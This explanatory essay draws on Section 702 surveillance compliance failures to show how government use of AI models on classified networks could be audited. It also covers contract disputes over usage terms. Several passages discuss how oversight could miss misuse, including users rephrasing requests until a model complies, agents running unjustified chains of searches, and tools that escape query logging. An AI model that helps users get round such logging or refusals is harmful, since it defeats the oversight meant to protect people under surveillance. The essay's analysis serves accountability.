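# Auditing classified AI use: what surveillance compliance failures show

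## How surveillance is overseen and how AI came to classified networks

Auditing classified AI use means checking whether a government agency follows the rules when it runs an AI model on a network cleared for secret information. AI models arrived on these networks recently, and outsiders cannot see what happens there, so the public knows little about how agencies use them. Surveillance has a much longer public record. Since 2008, US agencies have collected foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Judges, inspectors general and government lawyers have described in court opinions and reports how staff broke the program's rules and how the violations were discovered. That record is the closest available thing to a test of how auditing works in secret.

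### What Section 702 collects

Under the older parts of FISA, the government must get a court order for each target by showing a judge probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 does not require individual orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) a certification each year that sets out the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect about Americans. If the court approves, the government can compel US phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications for up to a year.

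The agencies may target only foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. The law forbids targeting U.S. persons, who include citizens, permanent residents, most companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) puts the number of targets at 349,823 in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023, in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

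The agencies collect Americans' messages when those Americans communicate with a target. If a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Ohio, the agencies collect both the email and the cousin's reply, and they don't need to suspect the cousin of anything. Officials call this incidental collection. Nobody outside the government knows how much of it there is, and the lack of data was one of the complaints Congress heard before it last renewed the law, in 2024.

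Four agencies receive the raw material: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI. The FBI received material on only about 3 percent of targets in 2025, because the law limits it to targets relevant to an open, full national security investigation. It still faces the tightest rules of the four because it is a police force as well as an intelligence agency, and its domestic work leads it to search the material for Americans more often.

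### Queries and the query standard

A query searches data that an agency already holds, using a term such as a name, phone number or email address. Each agency can query only its own data. An official can use a query to retrieve a particular American's messages without a warrant, and most of the argument over Section 702 is about such queries.

The FBI's court-approved procedures set a three-part test for each query, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General sets out in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). (DOJ is the Department of Justice.)

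- The person searching must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence information.
- That person must have specific facts for believing that the query is reasonably likely to retrieve it.
- The search term must be reasonably tailored to find it without needlessly pulling in other information.

Suppose an agent has a credible report that a foreign intelligence officer is cultivating an engineer at a defense contractor. A search on the engineer's email address would probably pass. A search on every name in the contractor's staff directory would probably fail the second condition, since the agent has facts about only one employee. A search on the engineer's surname alone might fail the third condition if the name is common.

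The test depends on what the searcher intended and knew beforehand, so a reviewer who sees only the search term cannot tell whether the query was proper. The results do not settle the question either, since ODNI points out that a query with no results can be useful, for instance by clearing someone with a confusingly similar name.

The standard covers searches about both foreigners and Americans. For U.S. person queries, the FBI must also keep a record, write down its justification and, since the 2024 law, get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval in advance. The same law largely ended the FBI's power to search the data solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats of death or serious bodily harm and for the government's duty to produce evidence in litigation.

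The inspector general's examples of queries that failed the test in 2020 and 2021 include FBI searches on people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of involvement in the Capitol breach of January 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In each case, the users lacked specific facts suggesting that the searches would find what the rules allowed them to look for. The protest and donor searches were batch jobs, in which a single action runs many queries under one justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of violations.

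The volume has since dropped sharply. ODNI counts 57,094 U.S. person queries by the FBI in the year to November 2023, 5,518 in the next year and 7,413 in the year to November 2025. These figures count distinct search terms, so ten searches for the same email address count as one.

### The overseers and the duty to report

Six kinds of overseer recur in the surveillance record.

- The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which the Bureau created in 2020, audits its use of FISA from within.
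- The National Security Division, a part of the Justice Department, audits FBI queries and reports violations to the FISA Court.
- Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments, investigate particular practices, sometimes because Congress orders them to.
- The FISA Court, made up of eleven federal district judges whom the Chief Justice designates, rules on the procedures each year and can limit or end the government's authority.
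- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the privacy board), an independent agency within the executive branch, reviews counterterrorism programs and published studies of Section 702 in 2014 and 2023.
- The intelligence and judiciary committees of the House and Senate receive compliance reports twice a year and shape the law when it comes up for renewal.

ODNI also assesses compliance jointly with the Justice Department and publishes the yearly statistics. The six checks are less separate than they look, because the inspector general relied on the National Security Division's judgments about individual queries, and the Division works from logs that the FBI sends it.

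An auditor's finding reaches a judge through Rule 13(b) of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010). When the government discovers that it has used a court-approved power in a way that broke the court's terms or the law, it must "immediately inform" the judge in writing. The notice must cover the violation, the circumstances, any change in how the government will use the power, and what it proposes to do with the information it obtained. The rule makes no exception for small or accidental breaches. But the duty begins only when the government discovers a violation, so the rule depends on audits to find violations first.

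For the first several years of Section 702, the National Security Division's audits found no significant problem with the FBI's queries. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper ones, many of which the Division attributed to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. In October 2018 the FISA Court cited these repeated violations and found that the FBI's procedures, as applied, satisfied neither the statute nor the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The government responded in 2019 by requiring a written justification for each U.S. person query. Violations continued, and in September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent".

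One of the most effective fixes was changing a default setting in the FBI's search systems. The systems had included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out, and some staff searched it without knowing it. In mid-2021 the FBI began requiring users to opt in instead. The inspector general credits that change with eliminating most of the inadvertent violations, and says more broadly that oversight brought the past problems to light. That conclusion is fair, though about five years passed between the first signs in the audits and the new default.

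### Where the law stands

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues because the law lets any order already in force run until its own expiry date. Congress had set the law to expire on 20 April and then postponed the date. *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described that delay as kicking the problem down the road. According to lawmakers and congressional aides, the FISA Court had approved a new one-year certification in March. The government had not published the court's order when the Congressional Research Service wrote *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) later in June, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary on the community news site anoni.net, still described it as unpublished on 4 December.

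The old rules still apply to anything the government does under the March order, and the FISA Court still oversees it. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that this arrangement can last until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a court order for each target.

Congress is debating when to renew Section 702 as well as what the renewal should contain. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking it to restore the authority. Some members want to do so before the new Congress sits in January, by attaching renewal to the annual defense authorization bill, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, argued for acting quickly,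 saying that next year's version would be "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal in the outgoing Congress without major reforms, and told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to getting them. He and civil liberties groups have long sought a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. One bill before Congress would add that requirement, and another would extend Section 702 unchanged. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include renewal in the defense bill, and the question was still open according to the anoni.net summary of 4 December.

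### AI on classified networks

AI companies entered classified work through contracts, without a prior statute comparable to Section 702. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models built for national security agencies and said that only people who work in classified environments could use them. The following month it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. An award alone did not put a model on a classified network. OpenAI and xAI needed further agreements for that, which came in 2026.

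By then the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over usage terms, the limits a company sets on use in its contract with an agency. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to recount what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now styled Secretary of War) directed his department to write "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

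Anthropic's competitor xAI agreed that month to put its Grok model on classified systems for all lawful uses. At the end of February, within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. These terms appear similar to what Anthropic had asked for, but how much they differed depends on the wording of each and on whether they restrict anything the law allows.

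The Pentagon then moved to exclude Anthropic altogether. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco held that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the department's views on AI use. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary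 and allowed under the contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

Anthropic worried about how the Pentagon might use the model, and the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might interfere with it. Neither could easily check whether its fear was justified. The two rulings were about how the government treated a supplier, and neither decided whether an agency had ever broken Anthropic's terms. What a company can monitor on a classified network is a separate technical question.

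### Three senses of misuse

The dispute also shows that the word "misuse" is ambiguous. It can mean a use of AI that breaks the law, the agency's own rules, or the usage terms agreed with the AI company. A single act may break all three or only some of them.

An FBI agent who has an AI model search Section 702 data only for evidence of tax fraud would ordinarily violate the 2024 ban on searches that seek only evidence of a crime, even though software did the searching. Once the government discovered the violation, it would have to report it to the FISA Court.

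An agency's own rules can be stricter than the law. In June 2021 the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for batch jobs that would produce 100 or more queries. Suppose an agency applies that rule to AI, and an analyst lets a model run 150 searches without a lawyer's approval. Each search may be lawful and well justified, but the analyst has still committed misuse in this second sense. Internal auditors would naturally be the ones to catch it. An agency rule can also become law, as when Congress wrote a requirement for legal approval of batch jobs into the statute in 2024.

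Usage terms can forbid what both the law and the agency permit. Federal agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers, a practice that civil liberties groups want Congress to stop. If an agency lawfully bought and analyzed such records on millions of Americans, using Claude to build a profile of each person, that would very likely be misuse under a contract with Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans. Rule 13(b) would not bring it before a judge, because the rule covers violations of the court's approvals or the law, not breaches of contract. Under a contract that allowed any lawful use and set no other limit, the same project would not be misuse in this sense, and an auditor checking it against the usage terms would examine only whether it was lawful.

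## How far surveillance incidents are a guide to AI use

The surveillance record can guide the design of an AI audit only if the conditions that produced its failures also exist when AI is used. They largely do when a model searches stored data about people, which is close to what an FBI query does. Some other known uses are less similar. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a *Texas Law Review* note on AI and Section 702, cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and later in targeting operations in Iran. Surveillance overseers have little experience of judging whether a model picked the right target. But they have often had to establish, months afterward, who asked a secret system for what and why, and an auditor of any classified AI use will have to do the same.

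### What the two cases share

In an ordinary criminal case, the defense can challenge a search, which exposes some unlawful ones. Foreign intelligence surveillance mostly lacks that check. The law professor Emily Berman, in *Reimagining Surveillance Law* (2023), points out that most subjects never learn of the surveillance and that the FISA Court usually hears only the government, in closed sessions. Even defendants who learn that such surveillance produced evidence against them have failed to get meaningful access to information about it. If an analyst used an AI model on a classified network to profile someone, that person would have no more reason to suspect it than someone whose email address an FBI agent had searched for.

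The agency also keeps the log in both cases. Margulies (2021), in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, describes the result as regulatory capture, in which overseers defer to an agency because of its better information and personal ties. He notes that Justice Department reviewers had to ask FBI staff why they had run particular queries, and some staff said they could not remember. An auditor who reads an analyst's prompt months later will depend on the analyst's memory in much the same way.

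Passwords and clearances don't stop an FBI agent from looking up a neighbor or an analyst from asking a model about one, because the agency lawfully holds the data and both people have permission to use their systems. Such use is usually improper because of its purpose, which appears in a log only if someone writes it down.

### Where AI use differs

People make requests to an AI model in ordinary language instead of search terms. This can help an auditor, because the wording can reveal the purpose, as in a request to list a senator's foreign contacts before a vote. But a request can also single out an American without containing any name, number or address that software could flag.

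The *Texas Law Review* note explains that a conventional search system indexes the words in each document, so it finds only documents that share terms with the search. A system built on a language model converts each document and the request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the request's. A request for "people angry about the new base" could bring up an American's email that contains none of those words. The note infers that the NSA and CIA already have tools of roughly this kind, though redactions hide the details.

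The FISA Court has had to decide which automated steps count as queries. In 2023 it approved NSA procedures that exclude "processing" from the definition. Processing covers machine actions that identify, label or organize data without showing it to a person or putting it to use. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that mines data as it arrives, because analysts get nothing from it until they submit a query that meets the rules. The court also observed that automation can do harm with no human involved, as it would if an algorithm put an American on a no-fly list.

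AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, make that line harder to apply. One request may set off dozens of searches, each chosen based on the last result. Unlike a batch job, which runs an existing list, an agent's later searches are unknown when the analyst starts it, so a justification written at the start may not fit them.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that a human must start and justify every query, because the query standard demands specific facts before the search and current AI probably cannot supply them without first looking at the protected data. That technical premise looks weak, since an agent that had read a case file could write out the facts pointing to an email address before searching for it. Whether the court would accept reasons written by a machine is a separate, legal question. Restore the Fourth (2026), a civil liberties group, fears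 that AI will bypass the rule altogether, and argues that the government's plans make the question of whether each query needs a warrant look outdated.

Volume also makes auditing harder. Margulies reports that in 2017 the FBI ran 3.1 million queries on systems that included raw Section 702 data, and that the National Security Division reviewed "only a small portion" of the Bureau's queries. A thousand analysts who each sent a model 15 requests a working day would pass 3.1 million in about ten months, not counting any steps taken by AI agents. Margulies proposed in 2021 using machine learning to find patterns of error in past queries and warn FBI agents about new errors. Current AI models could also help with reviews, because they can read a written justification and compare it with the case file. Reviewers could then cover far more than a small sample, although they would still see only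 what was logged.

An AI model can refuse a request, which is a safeguard the FBI's search systems lacked because they returned whatever matched a query. A request to summarize an engineer's emails looks the same whether the analyst is acting on a credible report or a grudge, so refusals will mostly stop misuse that is obvious from the wording. If refusals are logged, auditors could also use them to find users who rephrase a request until the model complies. However, agencies may resist this safeguard, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

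AI companies also have a different role from phone and email providers. Those providers can challenge Section 702 demands before the FISA Court, as the Congressional Research Service explains, but their part ends when they hand over the data. An AI company supplies the tool that does the analysis and may have negotiated limits on its use, so it has a reason to ask about misuse. But it also has a reason to keep a large customer, and vague contract terms make that easier. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* (2026), a list of questions for Congress, quotes OpenAI's Pentagon contract as barring "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and stating that the system shall not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. It asks what "unconstrained" and "intentionally" mean. In a borderline case, a company could read either word in its customer's favor.

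The most important difference is legal. Congress required the agencies to have a technical means of recording each U.S. person query, and in 2018 the FISA Court ordered the FBI to take "serious steps" toward complying. No public statute or court order appears to require a record of every classified AI use. Existing rules cover a model that queries Section 702 data, but not one that analyzes records an agency has bought. Even within the Section 702 program, Just Security thought it necessary to ask whether the FISA Court had received a full description of the AI systems in use. Much of the public record on surveillance exists because the law required agencies to keep records and report violations to a judge. Without those requirements, AI misuse could be just as common but leave far less evidence.

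### The record holds only what somebody found

The surveillance record also contains only the failures that somebody discovered, so it is stronger evidence that a mechanism failed than that one worked. When reviewers find that staff kept running improper queries after a training course, they have good evidence that the course failed. When they find nothing wrong, either staff followed the rules or the review missed the violations.

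The early Section 702 audits found no significant problem with the FBI's queries, but it is unclear from the results whether agents searched properly until about 2016 or reviewers checked too little. Berman points out that years can pass without any sign of trouble when reviewers visit an office only at intervals and check a sample of its queries.

High compliance rates have the same weakness. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet from March, gives a rate of 98.9 percent for the U.S. person queries that the FBI identified and the National Security Division reviewed. Reviewers would get that rate if they examined 1,000 queries and found 11 violations. If staff also ran 500 searches through a tool that did not log them as queries, and half broke the rules, the official rate would still be 98.9 percent, but the true rate would be about 83 percent.

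Something like this may have happened. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the judge who renewed the Section 702 certification on 17 March objected to tools that agencies had built for processing messages. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, concludes that the 2025 counts of U.S. person queries by the FBI, NSA and CIA are all incomplete, and that any abuses through these tools are probably going undetected. The counts are incomplete if the tools ran queries that the agencies left out. It is reasonable to suspect that abuses are going undetected, but an absence of reports cannot confirm it.

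Outsiders cannot check this against the ruling, because it has not been made public. In a letter that Senator Wyden read into the *Congressional Record* on 30 April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to declassify the ruling within 15 days. On 24 September, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the legal deadline had passed almost two weeks earlier. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct. Court opinions often come out months late and with redactions, so delay alone does not prove concealment. Still, unless there is a leak, the public usually learns of a violation only after someone has found it, reported it and released the account.

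Selection distorts the evidence less where nobody can act without passing through the check. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board's *Review of FISA Section 702 and Recommendations for Reauthorization* (2023) describes how the NSA chooses targets. An analyst writes a justification, a colleague reviews it, and a specially trained adjudicator runs separate checks. The target's email address goes to the provider only after these steps, and the Justice Department reviews the targeting records afterward. PCLOB, the privacy board, reported in 2026 that compliance in targeting remained high. This is better evidence of success than the query rate, since an analyst has no obvious way to start collection without going through the checks.

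### Whether the violations are systemic

Berman argues that violations have been "the norm, not the exception" and that the present system makes them inevitable. Intelligence officers put security ahead of privacy because security is their job. The FISA Court hears only the government's side and depends on it to describe how a program works. Reviewers see a fraction of what happens, and the court has rarely imposed serious consequences. Berman accepts that most violations were inadvertent, but thinks this strengthens the case against the system, because rules that people regularly break in good faith are not effective.

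She proposes setting the rules well inside the constitutional limit, so that a small mistake does not cross that limit. She compares this to *Miranda* warnings. Courts exclude confessions that police obtained without the warnings, including some voluntary ones, because judges cannot reliably tell which confessions were coerced.

Margulies also finds "systemic flaws", but he locates them in the FBI's querying and its relationship with the Justice Department. In one case the government took eight months to tell the FISA Court about a violation, and said the FBI had needed the time to gather facts. The NSA's querying procedures, by contrast, had generally satisfied the statute. Margulies concedes in a footnote that a government review suggested noncompliance may have been "relatively contained, not pervasive".

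The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of volunteer citizens within the president's office, sees the same history as evidence that oversight worked. It found that the Justice Department "detected the problem and brought it to light", and blamed the violations on misunderstanding, complacency, bad system settings and weak internal controls at the FBI, all of which can be fixed. The Justice Department had identified only three cases of intentional misconduct among millions of queries, and the board found no willful misuse for political purposes. Klein (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said the 2024 reforms "are working" and cited the Justice Department inspector general's finding that noncompliant queries had fallen substantially.

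The board is right that official overseers found most of the known query violations, but they were often slow. The board says that oversight processes did not allow "timely detection" and that the pandemic halted in-person reviews, which delayed the discovery that training introduced in 2019 had not worked. The selection problem is also especially serious for the board's count of intentional cases, because someone who misuses a system on purpose has a reason to write a convincing justification.

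The disagreement matters for AI because it is about what caused the violations. If secrecy and mission pressure were the cause, AI use on classified networks will lead to violations too. A better-designed system could avoid them if the cause was the FBI's particular systems and habits. The contrast between FBI and NSA querying favors this second view, since both agencies worked in secret under the same law. But the NSA also had serious failures, including collecting communications it had no authority to collect, so secrecy may still be a cause. And the FBI's problems arose where many staff made heavy use of a convenient search tool under a rule they often misunderstood. An agency that gives thousands of employees a general-purpose AI model is likely to recreate those conditions.

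## Writing a rule that reviewers can apply

An audit compares what people did with what a rule allowed, so it works only if users and reviewers understand the rule the same way. From about 2016 to 2021, the FBI and the National Security Division understood the rule for queries differently. The Division reported thousands of the FBI's queries as violations, and the FBI, apparently at management level, insisted that some of the largest batches were proper.

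### Two readings of one standard

The wording of the FBI's rules was part of the trouble. In 2015 the Justice Department told the FISA Court that each FBI query had to be "reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence information or evidence of a crime". The FBI's written rules at the time told staff to design queries to find such material "to the extent reasonably feasible". The standard given to the court requires a reason to expect results, but an agent could read the FBI's rules as allowing a well-designed search on a hunch.

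The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Roles and Responsibilities* (2022) reports that each side blamed the other. FBI lawyers said the Division had changed its interpretation in 2015 without properly telling the Bureau, which led to numerous violations and almost made the FBI lose its Section 702 powers. The Division said the standard had been the same since 2008 and the FBI had misunderstood it. It said auditors were slow to notice because they saw only a limited sample of queries and only gradually got better at spotting improper ones.

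The two readings give different answers when an agent wants to vet a possible informant. A search for the person's name is designed to find any foreign ties, but the agent has no particular reason to expect any. The Division counted such searches as violations. FBI officials told the inspector general that many agents thought it irresponsible to work with a source without running such a search, because damning evidence might appear only in the FISA data. An agent who thinks this may understand the rule but consider it dangerous, in which case more training will not help. The FISA Court seems to have suspected as much in 2018. According to Just Security's *The FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinions, Part II*, the court blamed the violations partly on the lack of a "common understanding" between the FBI and the Division, but also wrote of possible "indifference" to the standard.

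Many of the disputes were about groups. In the two below, the searchers had a reason to be interested in the group, but the reviewers wanted a reason for each person. In August 2019 the FBI searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people. The Division accepted the searches for seven of them, who had ties to an investigation, and rejected the rest. The FBI defended all of the searches. In the search for donors to a congressional campaign, an analyst cited concern that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to such activity, according to PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence*.

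The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021) shows how loosely the FBI interpreted the standard for searches. For more than three years, one part of the Bureau regularly searched FISA data for people named in homicide reports, including victims, relatives and witnesses. The FBI argued that a search for a murder victim was likely to find evidence of a crime simply because the person had been murdered. It used a similar argument to defend searches for 133 people arrested around the protests of 2020, and also cited foreign intelligence information that the person who ran the searches had not relied on. The court rejected these defenses, concluding that the government was "of two minds" about the standard and that the FBI's interpretation was "unreasonably lenient".

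The court also explained why other safeguards would have little effect until the two offices agreed. Making staff opt in to FISA data prevents accidental searches but not ones that staff wrongly believe are allowed. A lawyer's approval may not help if the lawyer makes the same mistake.

A lenient reading can also distort the statistics. The FBI had to tell the court how many of its searches about Americans were solely for evidence of a crime. For March to May 2021, it reported more than two million searches about known or presumed U.S. persons and none solely for that purpose. The court said this "strains credulity". It suspected under-reporting, and pointed to a default setting that treated every search as an intelligence search and to the FBI's broad view of when a search was likely to find intelligence.

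The court could see the disagreement because the Division's notices had described the FBI's objections. By September 2021, the Division had informally told the court that future notices would leave out those objections. Leaving them out may make the notices clearer, but it hides the best evidence that two offices interpret a rule differently. Auditors of AI use should record such objections and report them with their findings.

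Disagreement also slows audits. The Division and the FBI's lawyers also conduct joint national security reviews, which check whether the Bureau had grounds to open its investigations. The two offices were supposed to issue each report within 42 days. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that reports for 68 reviews that ended between July 2015 and February 2020 took an average of 629 days, and only one was on time. A major cause was that both offices had to agree on the findings and neither could overrule the other. In June 2021 they agreed that the head of the National Security Division would settle disagreements unless the FBI appealed to the Deputy Attorney General.

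### Guidance with worked examples

On 1 November 2021 the Justice Department issued new query guidance, which the Division had drafted on the instructions of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco. It covers the query standard, how to recognize a query about a U.S. person, and batch jobs, and it gives examples of compliant and noncompliant queries. Examples help because they settle recurring cases in advance, so an agent who has read that vetting an informant fails the test doesn't need to work out what "reasonably likely" means.

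The FBI built a new training course around the guidance. The inspector general confirmed that by the end of January 2022, everyone with access to the data had either completed the course or lost access. The FBI did not release the guidance publicly until 24 April 2023 (Emmons, 2023, *FBI Publishes FISA Query Guidance From 2021*).

Compliance then improved. The Division's reviews in 2022 and 2023 found that users seemed to understand the standard better, and in April 2023 the FISA Court saw reason to believe that the FBI was "doing a better job" of applying it. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), from the digital rights group CDT, is more critical. It estimates that the FBI still ran more than 8,000 improper queries in 2022, or over 20 a day, and quotes an April 2022 opinion in which the court called the FBI's problems "persistent and widespread". That opinion is weak evidence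 about the guidance because it came less than three months after the training deadline. The 2022 estimate is better evidence, although the number of violations can stay high while the rate falls if staff run enough queries.

Later figures are better. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that in the year after the 2024 law, the Division found that only 18 of 9,089 U.S. person queries, about 0.2 percent, lacked a sufficient factual basis. Typing errors accounted for twice as many failures. The FBI had by then changed its default settings and begun requiring specific written reasons and a lawyer's approval, so we cannot tell how much the guidance contributed. But some agreement on the standard was probably necessary, because the other changes alone could not have settled a dispute about searches that FBI managers were willing to defend.

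Guidance also has to reach everyone who uses it. In the same period, the Division found 66 undermarks, queries about a U.S. person that the user labeled as not about one. One user who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of them.

### When the interpretation is secret

Users and reviewers can also share an interpretation of a rule that nobody outside the government knows about. Suppose government lawyers conclude in a classified opinion that an AI model has not "searched" an American's messages unless a person reads the result. Analysts follow the opinion, and auditors who apply it find full compliance. A member of Congress who voted for the law might consider every one of these uses a violation.

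In a letter to colleagues on 13 April, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) warned that "multiple administrations have relied on a secret legal interpretation" of Section 702 that directly affects Americans' privacy rights. He left a classified letter on the subject with House Security, where members and cleared staff could read it. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that, according to two staffers, the classified letter had drawn a lot of attention. In a March speech quoted in Schneier on Security's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026), Wyden said that he had asked successive administrations for years to declassify the matter and that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned of it.

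Wyden treats the secret interpretation as separate from the still-secret FISA Court ruling of March 2026, which is about agencies failing to follow the rules. The interpretation is about what the government thinks the rules mean, so it could affect many people without producing a violation for an auditor to find.

Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* recalls that Wyden gave a similar warning in 2011 about a secret reinterpretation of surveillance law. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the FISA Court had accepted a reading of "relevant" in the Patriot Act that let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An auditor who checked only whether the NSA was following the court's orders would have had no reason to object to the collection itself.

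In his public letter, Wyden does not identify the agencies involved, the part of Section 702 at issue or the number of Americans affected, and he does not say whether the FISA Court has approved the interpretation. His warning is good evidence that the interpretation exists, because he sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and has access to classified material. It is weaker evidence that the interpretation is wrong, since the public has heard only from a critic. The government may also have a legitimate reason for secrecy if publication would reveal how it collects intelligence.

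An audit can address part of the problem without publishing anything. The agency would give its auditors every legal opinion it uses to interpret the rule. The auditors would report to the congressional committees how many uses depend on each opinion. If 4,000 uses were compliant only because of one classified memo, Congress could decide whether it agreed with the memo.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

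Secret legal interpretations matter for AI contracts because the Pentagon wants suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Under that term, whether an auditor finds a use permissible depends on what the government's lawyers consider lawful, and the company may not have access to their opinions.

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that lawmakers and courts, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on military power because they answer to the public or to the Constitution. Commanders also need to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. For auditors, a single legal standard is simpler than different terms for each model. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, so it apparently saw no need for a separate ban.

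Anthropic still wanted its own limits. The case for them is that the law allows some of what they would prevent. Wyden notes that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, recently confirmed in public testimony that the Bureau buys sensitive information on Americans, including location data. A model can combine millions of such records, far more than any team of analysts could read, so a limited practice can become sweeping while remaining lawful.

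OpenAI's contract accepts the Pentagon's term, which allows use for "all lawful purposes", and adds restrictions on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions. The company argues that these restrictions will hold because it runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, keeps security-cleared staff involved and can end the contract if the government breaches it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best".

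The first version of the contract protected Americans' "private information", but SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that this wording did not rule out using personal data bought from brokers. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause covering "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. An auditor could have approved a project to profile Americans from purchased data under the February wording and rejected it under the March wording.

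Other assurances are harder to audit. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement, but the clauses OpenAI has published contain no such limit. OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stands today, so later changes could not loosen the terms. But the published clauses give a specific date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They cite statutes by the year Congress passed them, which does not by itself exclude later amendments. Even if the contract fixes the text of the law, a new classified opinion could change how the government interprets it.

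### Terms that support opposite findings

The "mass" in "mass surveillance" can refer to the number of people whose data a model processes or the number whom officials watch. Suppose an analyst gives a model purchased location records for 40,000 phones near a naval port, and the model picks out 12 owners for the analyst to examine. An auditor who counts everyone in the data will find mass surveillance, while one who counts only people whose information reached a human will find 12 individual inquiries and pass the project. The government could defend the narrower count by citing the exemption for machine processing in the NSA's query procedures.

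The ban on domestic surveillance in OpenAI's amended contract applies only when the system is "intentionally used" for that purpose. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map the contacts of a foreign smuggling ring, knowing that about 3,000 of them will be Americans. The ban doesn't cover this use if "intentionally" refers only to the analyst's aim, because the target is foreign, but it does if people also intend the consequences they know will follow. Surveillance law supports the lenient reading, since Section 702 forbids intentionally targeting Americans but permits incidental collection of their messages. The amendment's ban on "deliberate tracking" has the same ambiguity.

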